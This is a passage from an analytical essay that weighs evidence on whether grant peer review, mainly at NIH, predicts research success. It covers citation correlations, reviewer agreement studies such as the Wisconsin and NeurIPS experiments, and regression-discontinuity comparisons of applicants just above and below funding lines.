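Lindner and Nakamura's objection to citations would apply even if NIH funded everyone. Scientists cite only a small fraction of the relevant papers, and they cite strong, statistically significant results much more often than equally relevant studies with small or null effects. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations report effects that other scientists could not reproduce. A careful experiment that finds no effect may be very valuable because it saves other laboratories from trying the same thing, yet receive few citations. Lindner and Nakamura also worry that more emphasis on citations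 would give scientists even more reason to exaggerate.

These are good reasons to distrust citations, but they don't show that panels do better than the correlations suggest. Whether panels do better depends on the kind of error in citations. Suppose the real value of research correlates at 0.3 with scores and at 0.5 with citations. If nothing else connects scores with citations, the two will correlate at only 0.15, and the panels will look half as good as they are.

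Something other than the quality of the research may well link scores to citations. In Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, an interview about the largest NIH study, Agha describes the "Matthew effect", in which a famous scientist may get both a better score and more citations without doing better research. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* offers this as one explanation for why the best-scored 2% of grants stand out. The results for first-time grant holders count against fame as the main explanation. But reviewers and the scientists who later cite the work often belong to the same field and may share its fashions, and controlling for an applicant's record can't remove that influence.

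Citations also take time to accumulate. The NIH data include citations up to 2013, so a grant from 1980 had 33 years to collect them and a grant from 2008 had five. Comparing grants from the same year corrects for this difference but still undervalues work that other scientists are slow to appreciate. Because a few grants receive a large share of all citations, a panel's apparent success depends heavily on where those few happened to fall in its ranking.

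The alternatives also have problems. Patents are closer to practical use, but they favour work that a company can sell. New drugs are closer still to what the public wants from NIH, but a drug may draw on decades of papers from many laboratories. Dividing the credit between grants would therefore be largely guesswork, and nearly every grant would get no credit. Funders could pay other laboratories to repeat the main experiments, but this would only test whether the results are true, not whether they matter.

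Expert judgement of finished projects is probably the closest match to what NIH asks its reviewers to predict. Experts can credit a useful null result and mark down a famous paper that didn't hold up. A funder can hide the original scores from them, but it can't easily hide who did the work or how often other scientists have cited it, so some of the same biases would return.

### The clean test

Lindner and Nakamura describe a proper test. The funder would pick projects at random from the entire range of applications. The scientists would carry them out as proposed, without changes in response to the reviews, and the funder would judge the results by a measure that accounts for their validity. Hiding the scores from applicants, staff and the eventual judges would also make sense, so that a bad score couldn't discourage a team or influence the verdict on its work.

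The wartime pilot study used much the same design. A psychology department also did so, on a smaller scale, when it admitted doctoral students without regard to their scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard admissions test. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.70 between the scores and performance among the 138 students who enrolled, considerably higher than studies of the GRE usually find.

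At NIH, panels would have to score every application, including the half they don't normally discuss. NIH would still have to exclude anything unsafe or unethical, so the awards would not cover the full range of applications. If the correlation among all applications is 0.28, about 100 random awards would give an 80% chance of detecting it, provided the outcome measure is less skewed than raw citations. That is about 3% of the roughly 3,400 new R01s that NIH funded each year in Lindner and Nakamura's data.

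A test of that size would be fairly cheap and could show whether panels can tell good proposals from bad ones. But it wouldn't show whether they can rank the good ones, and those are the decisions funders find hardest. Only about 20 of the 100 awards would go to applications in the top 20 percentiles, and detecting a correlation of 0.09 in that range takes around 1,000 grants, which would make the test about ten times as expensive.

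No funder appears to have published such a test since Lindner and Nakamura wrote in 2015. LSE's *Fundable but not funded* (2016) proposed a related trial, in which a funder would randomly split supportable applications into two groups, then choose winners by peer review in one and by lottery in the other. This would compare two ways of choosing among acceptable proposals but leave out the weak ones. Several funders have since tried lotteries, and the Research on Research Institute's *The Experimental Research Funder's Handbook* includes case studies from Germany, Switzerland and Austria. But as Wang notes, these lotteries generally draw from proposals that have already passed a quality threshold.

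NIH came closest to such a test when an economic stimulus law let its heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 R01s that it would otherwise have rejected, alongside 458 that met its usual standard. Wang reports that Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. But the extra grants were smaller and shorter, so this comparison has the same weakness as Lauer and colleagues' per-dollar results.

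Wang avoided the problem of missing outcomes by studying papers instead of grants. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects, many of which appear elsewhere and collect citations. Wang took 10,625 submissions rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones ICLR should have taken if it had accepted 10% more papers. Choosing those with the highest average scores gave a mean citation percentile 6.6 points higher than choosing by lottery. The scores therefore helped somewhat to predict citations even among rejected papers, although Wang found citation records for only about 70% of them. ICLR's reviewers also had an easier task than a funding panel, because they could read the results.

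## Would another set of reviewers have chosen the same proposals?

To test whether scores predict success, a funder has to pay for the research and wait years for results. Testing whether reviewers agree is much cheaper, because researchers only have to give the same proposals to two sets of reviewers and compare the scores. If a second panel would have picked different winners, an applicant's result depends heavily on who happened to review the application. Agreement between the panels, however, doesn't prove that either is right.

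### Twenty-five cancer applications

In the best-known recent test, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison staged their own reviews because NIH keeps its reviews confidential. They obtained 25 real applications in cancer research, recruited 43 reviewers and copied NIH's procedure. The estimated correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same application was zero, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.14. Reviewers agreed no more in their written critiques than in their scores.

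In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier attributes part of the disagreement between reviewers to how they turn weaknesses into scores. Each reviewer did this consistently from one application to the next, but reviewers differed from one another. One might list four weaknesses and give a 2, while another lists four and gives a 5.

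Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated that correcting for each reviewer's general tendency to mark high or low would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, so knowing that someone marked the last proposal harshly does little to help a funder correct their next score. They also cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, which found no clear evidence that any method works.

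### What averaging can do

Funders rarely rely on one reviewer. When they average several scores, the opinion that reviewers share remains in the average, while their individual quirks partly cancel out. Suppose any two reviewers' scores correlate at r. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability R of the average of k independent reviewers:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43, and the average from ten has a reliability of 2/2.8 ≈ 0.71. So if two separate groups of three scored the same proposals, their averages would correlate at about 0.43.

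The formula gives 0.88 for a panel of 30, but that figure holds only if all 30 form their opinions independently. NIH's panel members don't, so the true figure is probably much closer to 0.43.

In the Norwegian data, a single reviewer's reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Funders averaged the scores of three to five reviewers, and these averages had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. It would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. Reliability can also differ a lot between fields. *Peer review of grant applications in biology and medicine* (Reinhart, 2009) found a reliability of 0.45 for biology and 0.20 for medicine at the same Swiss funder.

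### Good proposals are harder to tell apart

Pier's result of zero is far below all of these. A group of statisticians replied that it should not be generalized to all peer review, because all 25 applications were fairly good. NIH had funded 16 of them at the first attempt and the other nine after revision, although Pier's reviewers saw the original, unsuccessful versions of those nine. This is range restriction again, as with the wartime pilots. When proposals differ little in quality, most of the variation in their scores comes from the reviewers.

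The statisticians had scores for a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, good and bad. Across the whole sample, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.34, which gives 0.61 for three reviewers combined. When they kept only the best-scored 69% of applications, or any smaller top share, the estimate fell to zero.

The statisticians' method hides agreement about the best applications, because they selected those applications using the same scores that they then compared. Marks of 1 and 5 give the same average as marks of 3 and 3, so among proposals with similar averages, a high mark from one reviewer has to be balanced by a low mark from another. If scores followed a bell curve and reviewers agreed equally well about good and bad proposals, this method would still give an estimate of zero once the worst 45% or so were removed. With the real scores, the estimate reached zero with only the worst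 31% removed, so reviewers probably do agree more about weak proposals than about good ones, but by less than the estimate of zero suggests.

A fairer test would send one group's favourites to new reviewers. On the same bell-curve assumption, if three reviewers picked the top fifth, new reviewers would still have a reliability of about 0.21 each. Pier's confidence interval lies entirely below that, even though the sample included applications that NIH had initially rejected. Real NIH scores cluster at the good end, so the 0.21 figure is only a rough estimate, but range restriction probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

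A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 applications from 12 areas of science, with about 26 people reading each one. NIH had funded half of the applications at the first attempt. The other half were first versions that NIH had rejected before funding later versions. The applications' original NIH scores ran from 1.4 to 5.7, a wider range than among the applications funders usually struggle to choose between.

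The reliability of three reviewers was still only about 0.2, which implies 0.08 for one reviewer. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers, or at least 17 when they rated the importance of the research. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because anyone can count papers and earlier grants, which makes agreement easy whether or not the count predicts anything. The reviewers never met to discuss the applications, so the experiment covers only the first stage of NIH review.

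High agreement among reviewers may not mean that they would choose the same proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* reports very high agreement among reviewers of applications for the European Union's research fellowships, and suggests that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals. If nearly every proposal gets between 85 and 95 out of 100, reviewers' scores will be within a few points of each other even if they disagree completely about which proposals are best. In Norway, the funder whose reviewers gave the most similar scores to each proposal also had the lowest reliability, because its scores varied least from one proposal to another.

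### How often the decision would change

A reliability of 0.4 or 0.6 is hard to picture, so several studies have instead counted how many funding decisions would change with different reviewers. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that the National Science Foundation had already judged. About a quarter of the decisions would have changed, compared with half if both sets had been made by coin toss.

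Mayo and colleagues (2006) studied a competition in which many reviewers had ranked the same proposals, and worked out what would have happened if only two of those reviewers had been assigned. According to Wang, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cut-off between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on the pair.

Graves and colleagues examined the 2009 project grants of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (2011). To simulate other panels, they redrew the panel members' scores at random many times and recalculated which proposals would be funded. Of the 620 proposals that had been funded, 59% missed out in at least some of the draws. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications were funded in every draw.

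The 59% includes proposals that lost only occasionally, so it doesn't mean that most of the winners would lose in a rerun. But the redrawn scores all came from people who had sat on the same panel, so we can't tell from them how much the results might have differed with another panel, which would have had its own discussion.

### What happens when the panel talks

In a Finnish experiment, discussion did not make panels' scores more reliable, although it gave reviewers a chance to point out fatal flaws that others had missed and to clear up misunderstandings. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that judged the same 65 health research applications. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of the scores that members had given beforehand.

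*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes the meetings in the Wisconsin experiment. Four panels of 8 to 12 people reviewed applications from the same set of 25. The table shows their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| | Assigned reviewers, before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel's final scores |
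| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The panels reached different conclusions, though within each one, people with different opinions seemed to reach a reasonable consensus. An application under the pseudonym "Abel" received a final score of 20 from one panel, 29 from another and 50 from a third, while the fourth panel didn't discuss it. Before the meetings, the four groups of assigned reviewers had given it average scores between 2.0 and 3.7, equivalent to final scores of 20 and 37.

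Pier and colleagues recorded the meetings and found 71 moments when panel members justified or challenged a score. In one, a member told a reviewer that the description sounded more like a 5 than a 4, and the reviewer explained that the 4 was meant to encourage the applicant. Exchanges like this can help a panel agree on what a 4 means, but another panel may settle on a different meaning. NIH's percentiles correct for a panel's generosity to everyone, but not for its generosity to a particular applicant, such as Abel.

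Only 12 applications came before more than one panel, so the drop from 0.23 to −0.05 could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that discussion doesn't increase agreement between panels, since the Finnish experiment found the same. But discussion does affect who wins. Wang cites Carpenter and colleagues (2015), who found that it moved about one application in ten across a hypothetical funding line, more often from above it to below.

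### Two committees at a machine-learning conference

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, ran this kind of test on a much larger scale by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The reviewers judged finished papers, which should be easier than judging proposals, and in 2021 they didn't know the test was happening. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

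| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random choice | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

Disagreeing on 23% of papers and replacing half of the accepted papers are the same result. The first sounds far less serious because both committees reject most submissions, and those shared rejections make up most of the agreement. In 2021, random choice would have replaced 77% of the accepted papers.

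The committees agreed even less when they were more selective. One chose 29 papers for talks or special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, little more than expected by chance. These choices partly reflect what would interest a broad audience, so they may be more subjective than ordinary acceptance. The result should still worry funders whose success rates are falling, because reviewers agree less as selection becomes stricter.

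Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the split decisions why the committees had disagreed, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Sometimes one committee had found an error that the other missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite conclusions.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient markers, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was personal opinion that other reviewers didn't share, which makes the correlation between two reviewers about 0.5. The average scores of two three-reviewer committees should then correlate at 0.75, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The actual correlations were 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, as in the Wisconsin panels, and so looked more reliable than they were. In 2021, the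 correlation between committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after weeks of discussion among reviewers.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores and citations had a correlation of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

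Some of this difference arises because accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, this alone would reduce the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.15. The remaining difference is just small enough that chance could explain it, so the evidence that reviewers are worse at judging strong papers is weaker than it looks. Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations.

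### How much does disagreement limit prediction?

Suppose an average score consists of the opinion that reviewers share plus noise, and that the noise has nothing to do with how the research turns out. Then

correlation of score with outcome = correlation of shared opinion with outcome × √R

Predictive validity cannot exceed √R, because no correlation can exceed 1. The ceiling is about 0.65 for three reviewers with a joint reliability of 0.43, and about 0.85 for ten with a joint reliability of 0.71. Reviewers would reach those ceilings only if their shared opinion predicted success perfectly. If it correlated with success at 0.5, predictive validity would be 0.33 for three reviewers and 0.42 for ten.

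The formula suggests that disagreement among reviewers is not the main reason NIH scores predict citations so poorly. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.09 among good applications. If the reliability of scores in that range is 0.2, as in Forscher's experiment, the ceiling is 0.45, five times as high. Dividing 0.09 by 0.45 gives a correlation of 0.2 between citations and the reviewers' shared opinion. Even if NIH could average the scores of hundreds of independent experts for each application, that average would account for only about 4% of the variation in citations among the good ones. This estimate is rough because the two studies covered different applications, but it suggests that hiring more reviewers would improve predictions only modestly.

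### Can disagreement be useful?

The ceiling holds only if the differences between reviewers' scores are noise, and defenders of peer review reasonably object that funders often choose reviewers because they know different things. Suppose a project's success depends equally on its statistics and its clinical importance, and that these two qualities are unrelated. A statistician judges the first perfectly, and a doctor judges the second perfectly. Their scores don't correlate, so the formulas would put both reliability and the ceiling at zero, even though the average of the two scores predicts success perfectly.

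So low agreement between individual reviewers doesn't by itself show that a panel is bad. But in this example, a second panel with another statistician and another doctor would reach the same averages as the first. The Wisconsin organisers spread expertise evenly across their four panels, and the panels still disagreed, so complementary expertise can't fully explain the low agreement. This is why experiments with whole panels are more informative than correlations between individual reviewers.

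Specialists don't agree more than other reviewers do. Contrary to their expectation, Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement was about 15% higher in reviews by outside experts, perhaps because experts notice more to argue about. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that expertise made little difference to whether two reviewers agreed that an application deserved funding. But Franzoni and colleagues found in Danish data that only the scores of reviewers with close expertise strongly predicted success, so a funder that picked reviewers who tend to agree with their colleagues might lose some of its best forecasters. However, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, found no link between disagreement and citations among 227 funded applications.

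Cortes and Lawrence argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it is better that they don't all make the same ones. A researcher whose good idea is rejected because of an unlucky draw of reviewers can try again, but that wouldn't help if every panel made the same mistake. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared elsewhere.

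## What do applicants just above and just below the funding line reveal?

Rejected applicants often keep working, so researchers can follow people on both sides of a funding line. They then have outcomes for the rejected applicants too, which studies of funded grants alone lack. The most careful of these studies look at applicants who barely won or barely lost. In one of them, the losers went on to write more highly cited papers than the winners. Such a result is mostly evidence about what grants do for the people who get them, and it doesn't prove that panels can't judge research.

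### The jump and the slope

Suppose a funder pays for every application at the 20th percentile or better and rejects the rest. Five years later, researchers count each applicant's papers and find these averages.

| Percentile | Funded? | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Yes | 9.0 |
| 15 | Yes | 8.5 |
| Just inside 20 | Yes | 8.0 |
| Just outside 20 | No | 7.0 |
| 25 | No | 6.5 |
| 30 | No | 6.0 |

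On both sides of the funding line, applicants published 0.1 fewer papers for each percentile point lower the panel ranked them. This slope reflects the panel's predictive power. At the line, output drops by a whole paper between applicants with almost identical scores, so that drop must come from the funding.

*Regression discontinuity* estimates the two effects together. In this example the fitted equation is

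papers = 7 + 1 × funded − 0.1 × (percentile − 20)

where "funded" is 1 for winners and 0 for everyone else. The jump is the number multiplying "funded", and the slope is the number multiplying the percentile. Either could be zero whatever the other was. If the panel had scored applications at random, the slope would vanish and the grant could still be worth one paper.

A cruder study that only compared the two groups could not separate the effect of the grant from the panel's foresight. Winners between the 10th and 20th percentiles average 8.5 papers, and losers between the 20th and 30th average 6.5. Half of that two-paper gap comes from the grant and half from the panel's foresight. A panel that scored at random would produce the same gap if each grant added two papers.

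The method assumes that applicants just inside and just outside the line are alike apart from the award. This can be true even if peer review predicts success well. In the example, applicants at the 10th and 30th percentiles would differ by two papers without the grant, but those at the 19.9th and 20.1st would differ by only 0.02. Even a perfect panel would rank some nearly identical applicants next to each other, and the funding line has to fall between some pair of them.

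Real funding lines are rarely so sharp, because staff pass over some proposals with good scores and fund some with worse ones. A "fuzzy" version of the method allows for this. Suppose 80% of applicants just inside the line get grants, compared with 20% just outside, and those just inside publish an average of 0.6 more papers. Crossing the line raised the chance of funding by 60 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a grant is 0.6/0.6, or one extra paper.

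Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line, a method called regression discontinuity, works only if crossing the line substantially changes the chance of funding. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, which examines NIH's fellowships for postdoctoral researchers, argues that the method does not fit many funding systems because staff have too much discretion. Now that NIH has told its institutes to stop relying on funding lines, researchers will probably find it harder to study its newer grants this way.

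### What a grant does for its recipient

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, applied the method to R01 applications that NIH received between 1980 and 2000. They estimated that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

Many of the applicants who missed out probably found money elsewhere, so the estimate compares having an NIH grant with having the next best alternative. It doesn't mean that NIH was paying $1.7 million per paper. It also isn't evidence of how well the panels judged proposals.

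*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) reports both the jump and the slope for recent PhDs who had applied for "Veni" grants of €250,000 from the Netherlands' national research funder. The funder awarded grants strictly in order of score. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
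| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for a mid-career grant from the same funder | 40% | 59% |
| Won one | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also collected about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the Veni grant. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly in later funding, so the gap is hard to attribute to ability.

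Narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant less often, but that explains only part of the difference. Among those who applied, about 44% of the narrow winners succeeded (26/59), compared with 25% of the narrow losers (10/40). If the winners who applied had succeeded at the losers' rate, about 15% of all narrow winners would have won a mid-career grant. The first award may have impressed later reviewers, or the money may have helped the winners write better proposals.

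Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications, citations or the h-index, a measure that combines the two, between applicants just below the funding line and those just above it. Across the full ranking, higher-ranked applicants did have more of all three after the competition. The panels' rankings therefore partly predicted who would be cited, but the grant itself had no visible effect on citations.

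The slope was about the same before the competition as after it, which suggests that the panels could have learned much of what they knew from the applicants' CVs. But they may also have noticed something the CVs didn't show. Suppose rankings correlate at 0.3 with applicants' earlier citations, and earlier citations correlate at 0.7 with later ones. If the rankings reflected only the earlier record, they should correlate with later citations at about 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). A correlation of 0.3 would mean the panels had noticed something more. The Dutch estimates are too imprecise to distinguish between 0.21 and 0.3.

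A larger study suggests that the effect of an early win is usually much smaller. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* summarises an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of applicants who won early funding later won more from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point overall gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, and the award itself accounted for only two or three points.

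This comparison is less exact than the Dutch one because most of these funders had no strict cut-off, so the researchers had to estimate one. RoRI attributes the effect mainly to winners applying more often, and found little sign that reviewers favoured them. When the researchers followed everyone, including people who never applied again, narrow winners and narrow losers had similar citation rates after the decision, as in the Netherlands.

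### Near misses who did better

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that junior scientists who narrowly missed NIH funding went on to outperform those who narrowly won it. The study covered scientists who had first applied to NIH within the previous three years and who sought an R01 between 1990 and 2005. It compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses, all within five points of the funding line on an adjusted score. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on ten characteristics, including their earlier publications and citations.

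Over the next ten years, the near misses who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers each as the winners did. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were "hits", among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The near misses also had about $270,000 less NIH funding per person over those years. In a fuzzy regression discontinuity analysis, their papers received an estimated 34% more citations, though the p-value of 0.046 is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

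Wang and colleagues suggest that failure taught the near misses something or made them work harder. They checked whether near misses had switched to more novel topics, found better-known collaborators, changed research direction or moved institution, but none of these explained the gap.

The obvious rival explanation is that the weaker near misses gave up. In the year after the decision, the share of near misses still active at NIH was about 11 percentage points lower than the share of winners. If the people who left would have written the least-cited papers, their departure would raise the group's average citations even if no one improved.

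A rough calculation suggests that the extra departures alone can't explain the result. It assumes that both groups would have had a hit rate of 13.3% if everyone had stayed. If 11% of the near misses left, and they would have written 11% of the group's papers with no hits, the rate among the rest would rise to 14.9% (13.3/0.89), which is still below the actual rate of 16.1%.

In a tougher test on the real data, Wang and colleagues removed winners until the same proportion of each group remained. They chose the winners with the fewest hits and the most papers, which raises the winners' hit rate as much as possible. The near misses still had a higher hit rate.

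This test has a weakness, though, because winners and near misses may differ in which people stay as well as in how many. Suppose 100 winners and 100 near misses do equally good work. Sixty of the winners apply for another grant, regardless of how their research is going, while only the 50 most successful near misses do. To match the numbers, a researcher removes the 10 least successful of the 60 winners. If success follows a bell curve, the remaining winners will average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean for all 200, and the remaining near misses will average 0.8. The near misses will appear much better, even though rejection did not improve anyone's work.

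RoRI's study, led by Vincent Traag, favours this explanation. As at NIH, near misses who applied again had a higher citation rate for their papers between the two applications than narrow winners had. But the difference disappeared when the researchers included people who never reapplied. It also disappeared for every funder when they looked at applications ten years apart instead of five.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the near misses' advantage isn't only due to selection. Near misses and winners who remained active had looked alike before the decision. That doesn't rule out selection on how their work went afterwards, but Wang and colleagues also got the same result when they counted anyone still publishing as active, whether or not they had returned to NIH. Selection probably still explains a good part of the advantage. RoRI's larger study did not cover NIH, so it can't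 show what happened there, but it gives little reason to expect the same effect elsewhere.

Even if rejection did improve people's work, that wouldn't show that the panels had misjudged them, because the panels scored the applicants before any such improvement. Wang and colleagues also looked at clear winners, whose scores were well inside the funding line. These people had considerably stronger records than the near misses at the time of the decision, so the scores did reflect a difference between the two groups. Over the next ten years, the near misses who stayed performed about as well as the clear winners. That doesn't necessarily count against the panels, because here too the weaker near misses may have dropped out of the comparison.

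### Comparing all the winners with all the losers

Other studies compare winners with rejected applicants more broadly. In *A meta-evaluation of scientific research proposals* (2010), Bornmann, Leydesdorff and van den Besselaar examined applications in the life sciences and the social sciences. Winners did better on average than the rejected applicants as a whole, but the most eminent rejected applicants had a higher citation impact than the winners. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, cite the latter finding as evidence that peer review predicts poorly.

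The second finding compares the best of the rejected applicants with all of the funded ones, so it is weaker evidence against peer review than it sounds. Suppose a panel funds 100 people and rejects 300, and the funded group's later work averages half a standard deviation better than the rejected group's, which would be a respectable result for the panel. If the rejected group's results follow a bell curve, its best 100 will still average 1.09 standard deviations above that group's mean, well ahead of the funded group. For the funded group to match them, the panel's ranking would have to correlate with later success at about 0.6, close to the 0.64 of the pilot-selection test.

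Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015), in *Early career grants, performance, and careers*, followed up 260 early-career applications in the social sciences about ten years later. The winners did somewhat better than the rejected applicants as a whole, but no better than the best-performing rejected applicants. The winners nevertheless had more successful careers.

In both studies, the winners also received the money, so part of any advantage they showed could come from the grant, the time it paid for and the prestige of having won it. In the Dutch grant competitions, the best-ranked applicants collected about €450,000 more in later grants than the worst-ranked ones, and Bol and colleagues attribute 40% of that difference to the early award. Treating later funding as a sign of talent would therefore have given the panels credit for money that their own decision had attracted.

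This contamination usually makes the panel look better at predicting success than it is. If winners do no better than losers despite having more money, critics of peer review have a stronger case, provided the two groups really are comparable.

One way to separate the two effects is to compare funded and unfunded teams while adjusting for the panel's ranking. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) did this for the teams behind 1,263 proposals that had reached the second round of New Zealand's Marsden Fund, and also adjusted for the teams' earlier performance. Funded teams published 6–15% more papers, and 22–26% more when each paper was weighted by its citations. But the panel's ranking did not systematically predict which teams would succeed.

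This is real evidence against the panels' ability to rank good proposals. It doesn't show that they can't identify bad ones, because the first round had already eliminated the weaker proposals. A study of this size would also miss a correlation of 0.05 more than half the time.

### When NIH funded applications below the line

The cleanest way to remove the effect of funding is to fund applicants on both sides of the line. NIH did this in 2009, when an economic stimulus law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, gave it $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used some of the money to fund applications that panels had already reviewed but that it had been unable to afford. It counted 3,869 of these awards in 2009, worth $1.41 billion. The applicants had written their proposals without knowing the extra money was coming.

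Both groups received grants, so a difference in their results can't be simply because only one was funded. Comparing them therefore comes closer to testing the panels' judgement than comparing applicants just above and below an ordinary funding line.

Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars between the 165 extra R01s and the 458 regular ones funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). NHLBI would normally have funded R01s only up to about the 15th percentile. Under its plan, it used stimulus money to extend that to the 25th percentile, and to the 35th for early-career scientists. For most of the extra grants, it looked for projects that could make significant advances in two years.

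Staff therefore picked projects suited to quick results, which could have made the lower-ranked group look better than a random selection would have. Measuring output per dollar may also have favored this group, if projects are most productive in their first two years. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, the association between scores and highly cited papers also disappeared when output was measured per dollar.

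The comparison was also too small to show that the two groups were equal. If applications were spread evenly on each side of the 15th percentile, the groups would average about the 8th and 20th percentiles, roughly 12 points apart. Among NIH's better-scored grants, each percentile point corresponded to a difference of 9.6 citations, so the expected gap is about 120 citations per grant. With groups of 165 and 458 and a standard deviation of 605 citations, chance alone would typically shift the measured gap by about 55 citations. A study of this size would miss a true gap of 120 about four times in ten.

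Even if the measured gap had been zero, the data would still be compatible with the better-scored grants earning up to about 110 more citations each, more than a third of the average NIH grant's total. These figures give only a sense of scale, because Danthi and colleagues used an adjusted measure of citations.

To show that two groups perform equally, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole plausible range of differences falls within that margin. Suppose a funder cares about any loss of more than 10%. If researchers find that lower-ranked grants produced 2% fewer citations, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% fewer to 21% more, the difference is not statistically significant, but the funder still can't rule out a loss as large as 25%. An interval from 6% fewer to 2% more would justify treating the groups as equal for the funder's purposes.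 Haining Wang, who studied rejected conference papers, likewise points out that the heart institute's result did not establish that projects above and below the line were equivalent.

The problem is worse in smaller samples. Conor Gowder, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, describes a study of NIH's small-business awards in which 19 stimulus-funded projects did about as well as, or only slightly worse than, 479 regular ones on most measures. With 19 projects in one group, researchers can reliably detect only a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation or larger. Based on NIH's scores, they would expect a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations at the heart institute.

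A much larger comparison did find a difference. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared 2,790 stimulus-funded projects across NIH with 9,866 regular projects that had applied under the same funding announcements. In samples of this size, chance error is about a quarter of what it was at the heart institute. The stimulus projects had 9.9% fewer citations per project, counting only each project's most-cited paper, and 13.8% fewer per dollar. Smaller budgets can't easily explain the gap, since it widened after adjusting for cost.

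Stimulus projects also tended to start later, which left less time for their papers to collect citations. When Park and colleagues looked only at projects that began between May and September 2009, the gap in citations grew to 14–19%. This is roughly the gap expected from the largest NIH study. If citations fall by about 2% per percentile point, two groups 12 points apart should differ by about a fifth.

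The stimulus projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the most-cited 5% of the sample, but their chance of producing no papers was no higher. This also fits the earlier evidence that panels are better at spotting very successful projects than at avoiding unsuccessful ones.

The gap in citations almost disappeared once Park and colleagues adjusted for characteristics of the projects and teams, such as recent NIH funding, the institution's record and team size. That could mean NIH was mostly selecting on things it could have looked up. But they measured team size by counting the different authors on a project's papers. Projects that produce more papers usually have more authors, so adjusting for team size removes some of the success the panels were trying to predict.

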